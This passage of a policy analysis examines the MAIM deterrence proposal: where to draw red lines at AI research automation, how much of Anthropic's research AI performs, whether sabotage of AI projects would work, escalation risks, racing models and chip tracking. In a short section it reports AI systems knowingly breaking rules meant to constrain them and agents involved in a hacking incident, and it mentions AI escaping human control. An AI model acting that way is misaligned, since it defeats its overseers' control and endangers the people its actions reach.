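Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks has since described more concretely as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt.

Drawing the red line at recursion makes sense because a recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. That line also would not restrict most of the AI industry, so states could keep training models and selling services without provoking anyone.

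Hendrycks's version specifies both a number of AIs and a degree of autonomy. The number no longer distinguishes a recursion from ordinary work. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at once in August 2026, according to a Chinese news report by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. The line therefore depends almost entirely on what "fully automated" means.

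### Small steps and short warnings

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no event as clear as the launch of a nuclear missile. A laboratory automates a little more of its research each month, and no single month's change looks worth a war, a pattern strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis expects AI to help researchers more and more, without sudden jumps, so a rival could get very close to a recursion without taking any step that clearly counted as starting one.

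A laboratory could also keep people in charge in name only. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention had become the main limit on what the company's agents could produce. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A company that required a person to approve each experiment would not be doing fully autonomous research, even if that person approved hundreds a day without reading them.

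One remedy is to draw the line earlier, at developing models capable of a recursion. However, a model built to be a better programmer will probably also be a better AI researcher, whatever its developer intends. Abecassis concludes that the line would have to cover the most capable models in general. That would be awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to keep competing in AI.

The line also comes late in AI development. Abecassis calls the distance between permitted work and a decisive advantage extremely short. An AI that writes software by itself is acceptable under MAIM, but a similar system might soon design a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. The recursion might take only days or weeks.

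### Ambiguity and the power grid

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years. If it proved faster, they would draw red lines earlier, with wider safety margins, and use inspections to support them. This fallback is sensible, but it depends on inspections that rivals have yet to accept.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply more generally that a threat can work without a precise line, though they accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful. Governments can leave the threshold vague, keep talking about which projects alarm them, and refine the line as the technology changes.

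Proponents of a loosely defined red line compare it to laws that require people to behave "reasonably". Such laws guide behaviour, but courts decide disputed cases and the losing side usually has to comply. The United States and China have no such court. Each would decide for itself whether the other's laboratories had crossed the line, and might learn of a disagreement only when an attack began.

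Hendrycks and Khoja also draw a comparison with cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja infer that rivals don't want to find out where the line is.

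The inference is weak, because an event can fail to happen for many reasons. Suppose that, without any nuclear threat, the chance of a successful attack on the grid were 5% a year. The chance of getting through 15 years without one would be

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

so a quiet 15 years would tell us little about whether the threat worked. If the chance were 20% a year, a quiet 15 years would have a probability of only about 4% without deterrence, and would be much better evidence. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

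Even if the nuclear threat does protect the grid, a recursion differs from a blackout in two ways. A blackout is obvious, so the only ambiguity is how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but with AI research the two sides could disagree about whether anything had happened at all. A government might also accept a lot of risk to get superintelligence, while a rival gains little by blacking out American cities in peacetime.

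The American threat may even weaken MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might discourage China from using cyberattacks to sabotage American data centres. If vague threats deter as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they may also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on as a threat.

A vague boundary is tolerable when the worst cases are unmistakable. A laboratory with no human researchers, whose AIs design and train their own successors, would be a clear case of recursion. But a laboratory could become very dangerous before it reached that point.

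### How much AI research is automated

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, its AI, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In an April project, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

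In September Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research AI performs. The index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it did most of that work while people gave general instructions and supervised. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work that Anthropic measured. By the MAIM paper's definition, the company was therefore no closer to the red line in August than in February, although its research had changed a great deal.

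The index would also be a poor basis for a threat. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how much of this work AI was doing, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic can publish such figures freely because nobody has threatened to attack it over them. If a foreign government did, the company would have good reason to keep them secret or give itself lower ratings. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, public information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

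METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks until late October and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

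METR's evaluators had access to confidential evidence that no foreign spy could count on getting, yet they remained unsure. According to their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Anthropic also has its own thresholds, and they show how hard it is to tell when a laboratory has crossed a line of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company also appears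 to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If informed outsiders are still uncertain some months later, a government should not expect to identify the day a rival begins a recursion.

A line based on test scores would be more exact but not necessarily more accurate. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Anthropic, horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found the doubling time robust. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human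 testers' timings were systematically off. At that rate of doubling, such an error would move the date of crossing by nearly five months, and two governments with opposite errors would disagree by nearly ten months.

There is also evidence that people still do essential work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Reaching full automation might not produce an explosion either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation sooner but still thinks a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back progress. A state that attacked at the moment of full automation might therefore be too late, or might be attacking a project about to slow down anyway.

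Governments have said much less than companies about where a red line should be. Soon after the MAIM paper appeared, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that states did not yet operate by its principles. Neither the US nor China seems to have announced since then what kind of AI project it would sabotage. Anthropic, which would like the option of a verified pause, writes that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A threat of sabotage needs the same details.

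### Lines at chips, data centres and training runs

Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A limit on training size would fall between those two points and an intelligence recursion.

| Line | What an observer must establish | Harmless activity it would restrict | How a state could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | How many AI chips the factories make | New chips for any purpose | By using chips it already owns |
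| Chip concentration | How many chips are in one place | Large data centres for ordinary AI services | By linking many small sites |
| Training size | How many FLOP went into a model | Large models for medicine, education and so on | By using better algorithms, or improving the model after training |
| Intelligence recursion | Whether people still direct the research | Very little | By keeping people in charge in name only |

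The earlier lines concern things an observer can count. They are still somewhat arbitrary, since a training run just above a limit is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. But a state with 10% more chips than the agreed limit has plainly broken it, while nobody can say what it means to be 10% over the line into a recursion. Early lines also leave months or years to argue, inspect and impose sanctions before anyone has to consider force.

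Red lines drawn early in development would also cover many projects that were never going to produce superintelligence. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits, because he wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of deterring only its final stage.

An early red line is harder to defend with threats alone than a later one. A government might believe that its rival would risk war to stop a superintelligence, but not to stop a chip factory. It would be especially sceptical because both countries already have large data centres, so a threat would have to make them shut those centres down or open them to inspection, which is usually harder than deterring them from building.

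An agreement avoids part of this problem. If two governments have agreed to a limit, breaking it is a sign of bad faith even when the extra chips are harmless. Each side also gets something in return for its restraint. An early line therefore suits a negotiated cap better than a unilateral threat. Supporters of MAIM tend to prefer late lines because a threat of sabotage is believable only when the danger is grave.

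### A laboratory at 30%, 60% and 95%

Suppose that AI takes over a growing share of one laboratory's research, measured by how long the work would have taken people. The remaining human work limits the overall speed, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work, and does it s times as fast as people would, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

With s set at 10, and enough chips for all the experiments, the results are:

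| Share of research done by AI | Speed-up | Time to do ten years' research |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 7.3 years |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 months |
| 100% | 10 times | 12 months |

At 95% automation, the laboratory gets more than two thirds of the speed-up from full automation, while its staff still do real work and it can deny that it has begun a recursion. METR (2026) had a similar concern about an earlier Anthropic risk report, because METR thought the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

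At 30%, a rival following MAIM would spy and perhaps issue a private warning. Anthropic was near this point in August, if the work that Claude "led" is a fair measure. At 60%, the rival would have good reason to demand talks or inspections and to prepare cyberattacks, but the laboratory would still be well short of the published line. At 95%, the rival would still have to wait under a strict reading of that line. In practice, its leaders would probably want to act somewhere between 60% and 95%, at a point that neither government had named in advance. The inspectors whom Choussat and Khoja propose could reduce the uncertainty by asking staff who makes the decisions, if the governments had agreed on what counts as autonomous research.

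The rival might not have long to decide. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on very little data, but it suggests that a laboratory could go from 60% to 95% in less time than governments usually need to negotiate an agreement.

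The limits in a chip agreement would not depend on these percentages. If the agreement set a low limit on training, as the MIRI draft does, the laboratory would probably have to break it to train a model that could do 30% of the research. A limit as high as Aguirre's might permit such a model. The laboratory could then go from 30% to 95% by running more copies on chips it already had, and inspectors who checked only the size of training runs would find no violation. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to restrict the use of AI for AI research, which raises the same question of what "autonomous" means.

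Under Mazarr's strategy, no percentage would justify an attack. From 30% onwards, other countries would strengthen their defences and develop their own countermeasures.

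## Whether sabotage would work and what it could set off

Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM partly on the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilising AI project. Their critics expect sabotage to delay such a project without ending it, and fear that an attack could start a war. These two concerns are connected because a victim is least likely to tolerate the attacks that are most likely to stop its project.

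### Delay or defeat

David Abecassis of MIRI considers several kinds of sabotage and concludes that they would probably only slow a project down. If an attacker interfered with a model during training, for instance, the developers would probably notice, because they watch its performance closely, and they could return to a copy saved before the damage. If they noticed after three weeks and took another week to find the cause, a three-month training run would finish about a month late.

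Malicious software can also destroy equipment, as Stuxnet did. Abecassis writes that even this successful attack probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a training cluster, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days on the remaining chips (100 ÷ 0.89). AI chips come in different designs and belong to different companies, so one piece of software would be unlikely to reach them all. Operators who saw it spreading could also switch off the power.

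Stuxnet is only one case, though, and its makers were working in secret against centrifuges. A state that did not mind being discovered might do more damage at once. Also, when thousands of machines have to work together, the share destroyed is a poor guide to the time lost.

Whether physical attacks would work depends largely on how many sites the attacker has to hit. In a critique published in March 2025, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller argued that neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to any plan to destroy a rival's whole AI industry, but a state that wanted to stop one project might need to disable only a few very large sites, at least until the owner moved the work elsewhere.

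A delay can matter even if the project survives. The six-month delay in Delaney's forecast is roughly the lead that Wildeford and Delaney thought the United States had in 2025. Suppose the leader is 24 months from superintelligence and its rival is 30 months away. Sabotage that made the leader's remaining work take 25% longer would erase its lead. But if the leader retaliated with the same effect, its rival would need 37.5 months. Both countries would reach superintelligence later, and the lead would grow from six months to seven and a half.

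Some forms of sabotage leave the machines running. Delaney suggests that an attacker could stop a rival from trusting its model for military work by hiding malicious code in it, or merely by claiming to have done so. A commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article also counts stealing a model as a maiming attack, because theft narrows the gap between the two countries. Neither method would reassure a government that mainly feared someone losing control of the AI, and theft would add a second country that could lose control of it.

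The most direct evidence about whole campaigns of sabotage comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. Abecassis reports that in two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes could halt AI development.

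He calls this a limited sample. A bigger problem is that the rules of a game and the person running it determine how much damage an attack does, so the results mostly reflect what the designers expected. The exercises are better evidence about the players, who evidently found covert sabotage tempting and did not see it as a reason to stop. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against Chinese development of AGI, so specialists apparently do not think the existing games have settled the matter.

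### How reliable sabotage has to be

A threat can work without being certain to succeed, provided that the rival has a tolerable alternative. Suppose that success is worth G to a state, that it loses K if sabotage succeeds, and that holding back is worth W. If the chance of successful sabotage is s, racing is worth on average

(1 − s) × G − s × K

The state does better to hold back if W is larger than this, which means that

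s > (G − W) ÷ (G + K)

The earlier calculation about Rehman and colleagues' objection left out W, the value to a country of holding back. Suppose the country gains 100 if its AI project succeeds and loses 10 if the project is sabotaged. If holding back is worth nothing, sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time to deter the country. If holding back is worth 50, perhaps because the two countries have an agreement both find acceptable, a success rate of about 45% is enough.

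| Value of holding back | Sabotage costs 10 | Sabotage costs 100 | Sabotage costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% | 25% |
| 25 | 68% | 38% | 19% |
| 50 | 45% | 25% | 13% |
| 75 | 23% | 13% | 6% |

A state that expects its rival to carry on and win might also assign a negative value to holding back, such as −50. The required chance of successful sabotage would then be 150 ÷ 110, or 136%, so even certain sabotage would not deter that state. In general, the threat fails whenever a government would rather lose its own project than watch its rival finish one. MAIM is therefore unlikely to restrain one country while another races ahead. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also limit its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to back down.

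The formula assumes that leaders decide by average payoff. Abecassis points out that governments often avoid risk and might give up a project that was likely to fail, even if the prize was large enough to make it worthwhile on average. But he also expects fear, ambition and domestic politics to push some leaders towards gambles they would normally refuse. A government that feared losing might also let private companies press ahead and never make a deliberate decision to race.

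### Why critics expect a drift towards punishment

A state that cannot make its sabotage more reliable can try to make it more damaging to its rival. In the table, raising the rival's loss from 10 to 100 reduces the chance of success needed to deter it from 91% to 50%. However, losing one AI project can only hurt the rival so much. To make the loss as large as the whole prize, the state would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, as on the top rung of the escalation ladder. This is why Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to move from denial towards punishment, which he considers far more dangerous.

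Deterring a state from racing could require a punishment much larger than the prize. If sabotage works half the time, and the racing state loses 10 when it does, racing for a prize of 100 is worth 45 on average. If holding back is worth nothing, the expected punishment has to exceed 45. If the racing state thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival will carry out the punishment, the punishment has to exceed 450, over four times the value of the prize. An agreement that made holding back worth more than 45 would also deter racing, and neither side would need to threaten anything beyond the project.

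Such an agreement is worth having only if each side believes the other is keeping it. Suppose shared restraint is worth 50 to a state, while holding back as its rival secretly races is worth −100. If the state is 90% confident that its rival is also holding back, holding back is worth 35 on average, and sabotage has to work about 59% of the time to deter the state from racing. If its confidence falls below 60%, no threat of sabotage will deter it.

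This result matters to supporters of both MAIM and chip limits. An agreement may need a threat behind it, as *Superintelligence Strategy* argues, but a threat of sabotage is much more likely to succeed when the threatened country trusts that it won't fall behind by holding back.

### The seven contrasts with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear retaliation highly likely, and find that AI does not clearly meet any of them.

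| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | Nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for something else | Progress comes in small steps | No |
| Visible danger | The victim sees missiles in time to respond | States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge their abilities | No |
| Known attacker | The victim knows whom to strike | AI could imitate another country's methods | No |
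| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether forces would survive an advanced AI attack | Unclear |
| Reliable response | Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild or move | Unclear |
| Control of the weapon | Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | An AI might escape human control | Unclear |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how the standoff works | Governments do not yet follow MAIM's principles | No |

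Some of these differences weaken the case for MAIM less than others. MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so it matters less whether a state's forces would survive an attack. The risk of losing control of AI only gives rivals another reason to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja add that nuclear deterrence has worked even when its assumptions did not fully hold. Governments could also understand MAIM better over time.

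Doubts about reliability are harder to dismiss, because preemptive sabotage still has to work. Attribution also still matters, because although a developer may well fear sabotage that nobody could trace, its government has to decide whom to blame after an attack. If Russia sabotaged an American data centre and made the attack look Chinese, Washington might retaliate against the wrong country.

### From sabotage to war

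The victim's threats might also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Suppose domination was certain without sabotage, sabotage had a 50% chance of preventing it, and nuclear war would be ten times as bad for them as domination. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if it carried less than a 5% risk of nuclear war. A cyberattack might meet that test, but a missile strike on American soil probably would not.

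Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could exploit this caution. It could promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make it hard for China to tell how advanced they were. Wildeford and Delaney admit this would be risky, but do not find it obviously riskier than MAIM without coordination on red lines and escalation ladders.

Secrecy of that kind would worsen the danger that most worried Rehman and his RAND colleagues. Since neither side could easily tell when the other was close to the critical moment, each would watch the other with near-paranoia. The result, they write in a critique quoted by Mazarr, "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr adds that a country which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. The rival would therefore have a reason to strike early, and the country developing superintelligence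 would have a reason to hurry.

This could lead to a mistaken attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival's project is dangerous. Sabotage has a 60% chance of working now, but only a 20% chance in a year, when the project will be better protected. By then the government will know for certain whether the project is dangerous. Attacking now gives it a 24% chance of stopping a dangerous project, compared with 8% if it waits. A government that feared superintelligence more than war might attack immediately, even though the project was more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

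The same example supports MAIM's advice against hardening data centres. If sabotage would still have a 60% chance of working next year, the government could wait for better information without losing its chance to act, provided the rival could not finish first. A country that made its AI industry more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend, might be safer once the work was done, but the construction period would be tense.

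Rehman and his colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage can be a proportionate act of self-defence. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

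Delaney agrees that strategic thinking can change quickly, but notes that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, while physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current practice. Even if norms moved in MAIM's favour, a government whose data centres had just been attacked would probably see itself as the victim.

Starting with milder measures might keep such a dispute from becoming a war. Delaney notes that verbal warnings might not be enough, because China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, and Washington might assume China was bluffing again. A limited attack would be more convincing, but it would also give the United States a reason to retaliate.

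### AI agents and false alarms

AI could make a crisis of this kind harder to interpret. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that some AI systems have already knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. They cite, among other sources, investigations from August 2026 into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation examined how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the incident.

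If an agent broke into a foreign laboratory without orders, the victim might well mistake the break-in for government sabotage. A denial would not help much, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The problem would be worse if both countries had announced that they were preparing cyberattacks on each other's AI projects.

Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to decide whether an alarm was real. Secret sabotage is a further danger because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems. It might then overestimate its chances, and both sides could go to war expecting to win.

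### Would leaders choose preventive war?

A government could also attack deliberately. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND research mentioned earlier, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or deny them to rivals. They found an attack most likely when leaders expect the most from AGI. Import AI describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments, since telling officials how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, but not telling them seems irresponsible. MAIM faces the same dilemma because it can deter only governments that take superintelligence seriously.

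Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that leaders would attack. Many officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

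The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis only partly fits. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles, and everyone knew what such missiles could do. Leaders facing a rival's AI project would have to act on an estimate of what it might soon become. This uncertainty makes a deliberate war less likely than the stakes alone would suggest, but it also raises the risk of an attack based on a wrong estimate.

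Credible promises might reduce the temptation to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly commit to not using AGI for domination. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block attempts to build successors without that safeguard, but he doubts that it would accept such strict limits. China would also need a way to verify that the systems had these instructions.

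War could begin over chips as well as over data centres. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played a simulation called Intelligence Rising. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A ruling in a game proves nothing about Beijing's intentions, but the moderator thought that a measure much milder than sabotage could lead to war.

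Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the United States and China as two players whose economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to sabotage the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes made the competition less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because the chance to reward and punish each other often helps players cooperate.

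Root's simplest game supports MAIM's forecast that rivals will turn to sabotage, but not the hope that they will then hold back. The players settle into continual sabotage, much as participants did in the tabletop exercises. Conditions for cooperation could appear only after Root added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

### Why fear of catastrophe may not slow the race

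In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan (2026) doubts that shared danger would have this calming effect. He uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, and his model includes no attacks.

Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI or wait. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the player who waited, the follower, receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The average results are

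leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S) × π × V > I

however large D may be. Suppose that AGI is worth 200, costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of being safe, that the follower gets nothing, and that a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000. Leading is then worth −410 on average and following −500. Each player rushes to deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the "suicide region". It widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because deploying becomes a worse bet while waiting offers no protection.

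A nuclear standoff is different because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The payoff from waiting is about zero, so with the same numbers both players would wait.

A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to go first. If it rates its own chance of deploying safely at 60% and its rival's at 40%, a catastrophe it counts as a loss of 1,000 adds 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 200, to the value of going first. A government that fears catastrophe could therefore hurry more than one that does not.

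In the model, two identical players compete for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. The result depends most on a further assumption, that if one player waits, its rival will deploy. If both could wait, each would get zero, which is far better than −410. Tan contrasts his model, in which the players are already racing, with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which they choose before the race begins. In that earlier model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

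Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and the two sides are trapped only when each expects the other to go ahead. A version of the argument for general readers, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, is therefore too strong when it describes the world as currently trapped in the suicide region.

The players in Tan's model also cannot stop each other. If a follower could disable the leader's project, it might avoid both defeat and catastrophe, so the model gives some support to MAIM's claim that rivals would want to intervene. But the leader would then have another reason to deploy quickly, before a rival could sabotage its project.

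He expects good monitoring to calm the race as long as it shows that the rival is far from AGI. But a country that learned its rival was about to build AGI might deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defence, or, under MAIM, might attack instead. He proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the gains.

The follower's share of the gains would have to be large. In the example, players start to rush when AGI is worth more than 20, and giving the follower 30% raises that threshold only to 50. The follower would need about 49.5% for players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. The leader would also have to keep its promise to share after AGI had made it powerful enough to break that promise.

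## What chip counts can establish

A promise to hold back on AI development or share its gains is of little use unless the other side can check it. Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to count. Supporters of MAIM want to count them as much as supporters of caps do, but for a different purpose.

### How *Superintelligence Strategy* would track chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is and to keep these chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small hostile states. They call this part of their plan compute security.

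Tracking would start with sellers of high-end chips applying for a licence from an agency such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which already administers export controls. The application would name the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. A company with a good record might not need a licence if it reported every resale or move. Over time, the agency would build a history of each chip.

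Because sellers and buyers can lie, officers would also visit sites to compare the chips with the records. The paper gives the example of a company in Singapore that buys chips legally and then sends them to China. Between visits, cameras designed to reveal tampering would monitor the chips. If an owner said a chip was broken or obsolete, officials would confirm its disposal, since the owner could otherwise sell it and report it as scrapped. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips could face fines, prosecution or a ban on buying more.

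Chips could also report their own location after an update to their firmware, the built-in code that controls the hardware. The chip exchanges messages with several servers in known places, and each server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 km from it. Smugglers can delay a reply to make a chip look more distant, but they can't speed one up. To make the chip look closer, they would need another device, nearer the server, to answer in its place. To prevent this, each chip would sign its replies with a secret key stored inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the method to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

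A chip could switch itself off if it detected that it was in a forbidden country, or stop working unless a trusted authority periodically renewed its permission, much like the licences in Aguirre's plan. Firmware could also limit a chip's connections to chips on an approved list, or require permission before it switched from inference to training. Hendrycks and colleagues want these measures to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, though they do not expect any of them to be perfectly secure.

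### A count without a ceiling

MAIM relies on sabotage, but Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed it, also want a record of every high-end chip. When Scher and Thiergart surveyed the subject in 2024, they knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence.

A narrower version of the criticism is fair, because *Superintelligence Strategy* sets no limit on the number of chips that the United States or China may own. It predicts that a country's economic power will depend increasingly on how many chips it has, and it recommends that the United States manufacture more of them at home. A cap on how many chips a country may own would hinder that.

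Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain superpowers, but they want to limit what terrorists can do because threats may not stop them. Keeping a few thousand chips from a terrorist group might well stop its project, but losing that many would hardly affect a superpower. Chip records could provide some of the verification that Hendrycks and colleagues think any treaty between superpowers would need, but their plan relies on the threat of sabotage for deterrence.

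### What the same records would lack for a cap

An inspector enforcing a national ceiling would need to keep a running balance, as nuclear inspectors do for uranium:

chips held now = chips at the start + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed

The licences and disposal checks proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* would supply much of this information for American chips sold abroad, but not for the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make and sell in China. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its own chips if the United States sets an example, because neither country wants terrorists to have them. They cite the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure nuclear and chemical weapons material after the Soviet Union collapsed, as a precedent. The shared interest in keeping chips from terrorists gives China a good reason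 to keep careful records, but not necessarily to show them to the United States.

A cap would also require the United States and China to give each other's inspectors access. American officers already have a reason to visit foreign buyers of American chips, but export controls give Chinese officers no right to count chips in Texas. *How to Catch a GPU* analyses the technical side of verification in detail but does not work out how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

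The number of chips at the start may be the hardest figure to establish, because companies bought them for years without registering them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work will identify many of these owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

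If a country concealed 200,000 chips when the agreement began, its recorded total would be 200,000 too low even if every later chip were counted. The error would shrink as the old chips wore out, so a cap would become easier to verify after several years of monitoring new production. A government would have the most unrecorded chips to cheat with in the first years, when the cap is also hardest to verify.

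### Ways to find and count chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction contain AI chips. Distributed training could also let several small sites do the work of a large one. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

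Their simplest method needs no new technology. Each country declares its data centres and chips, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. If a share f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

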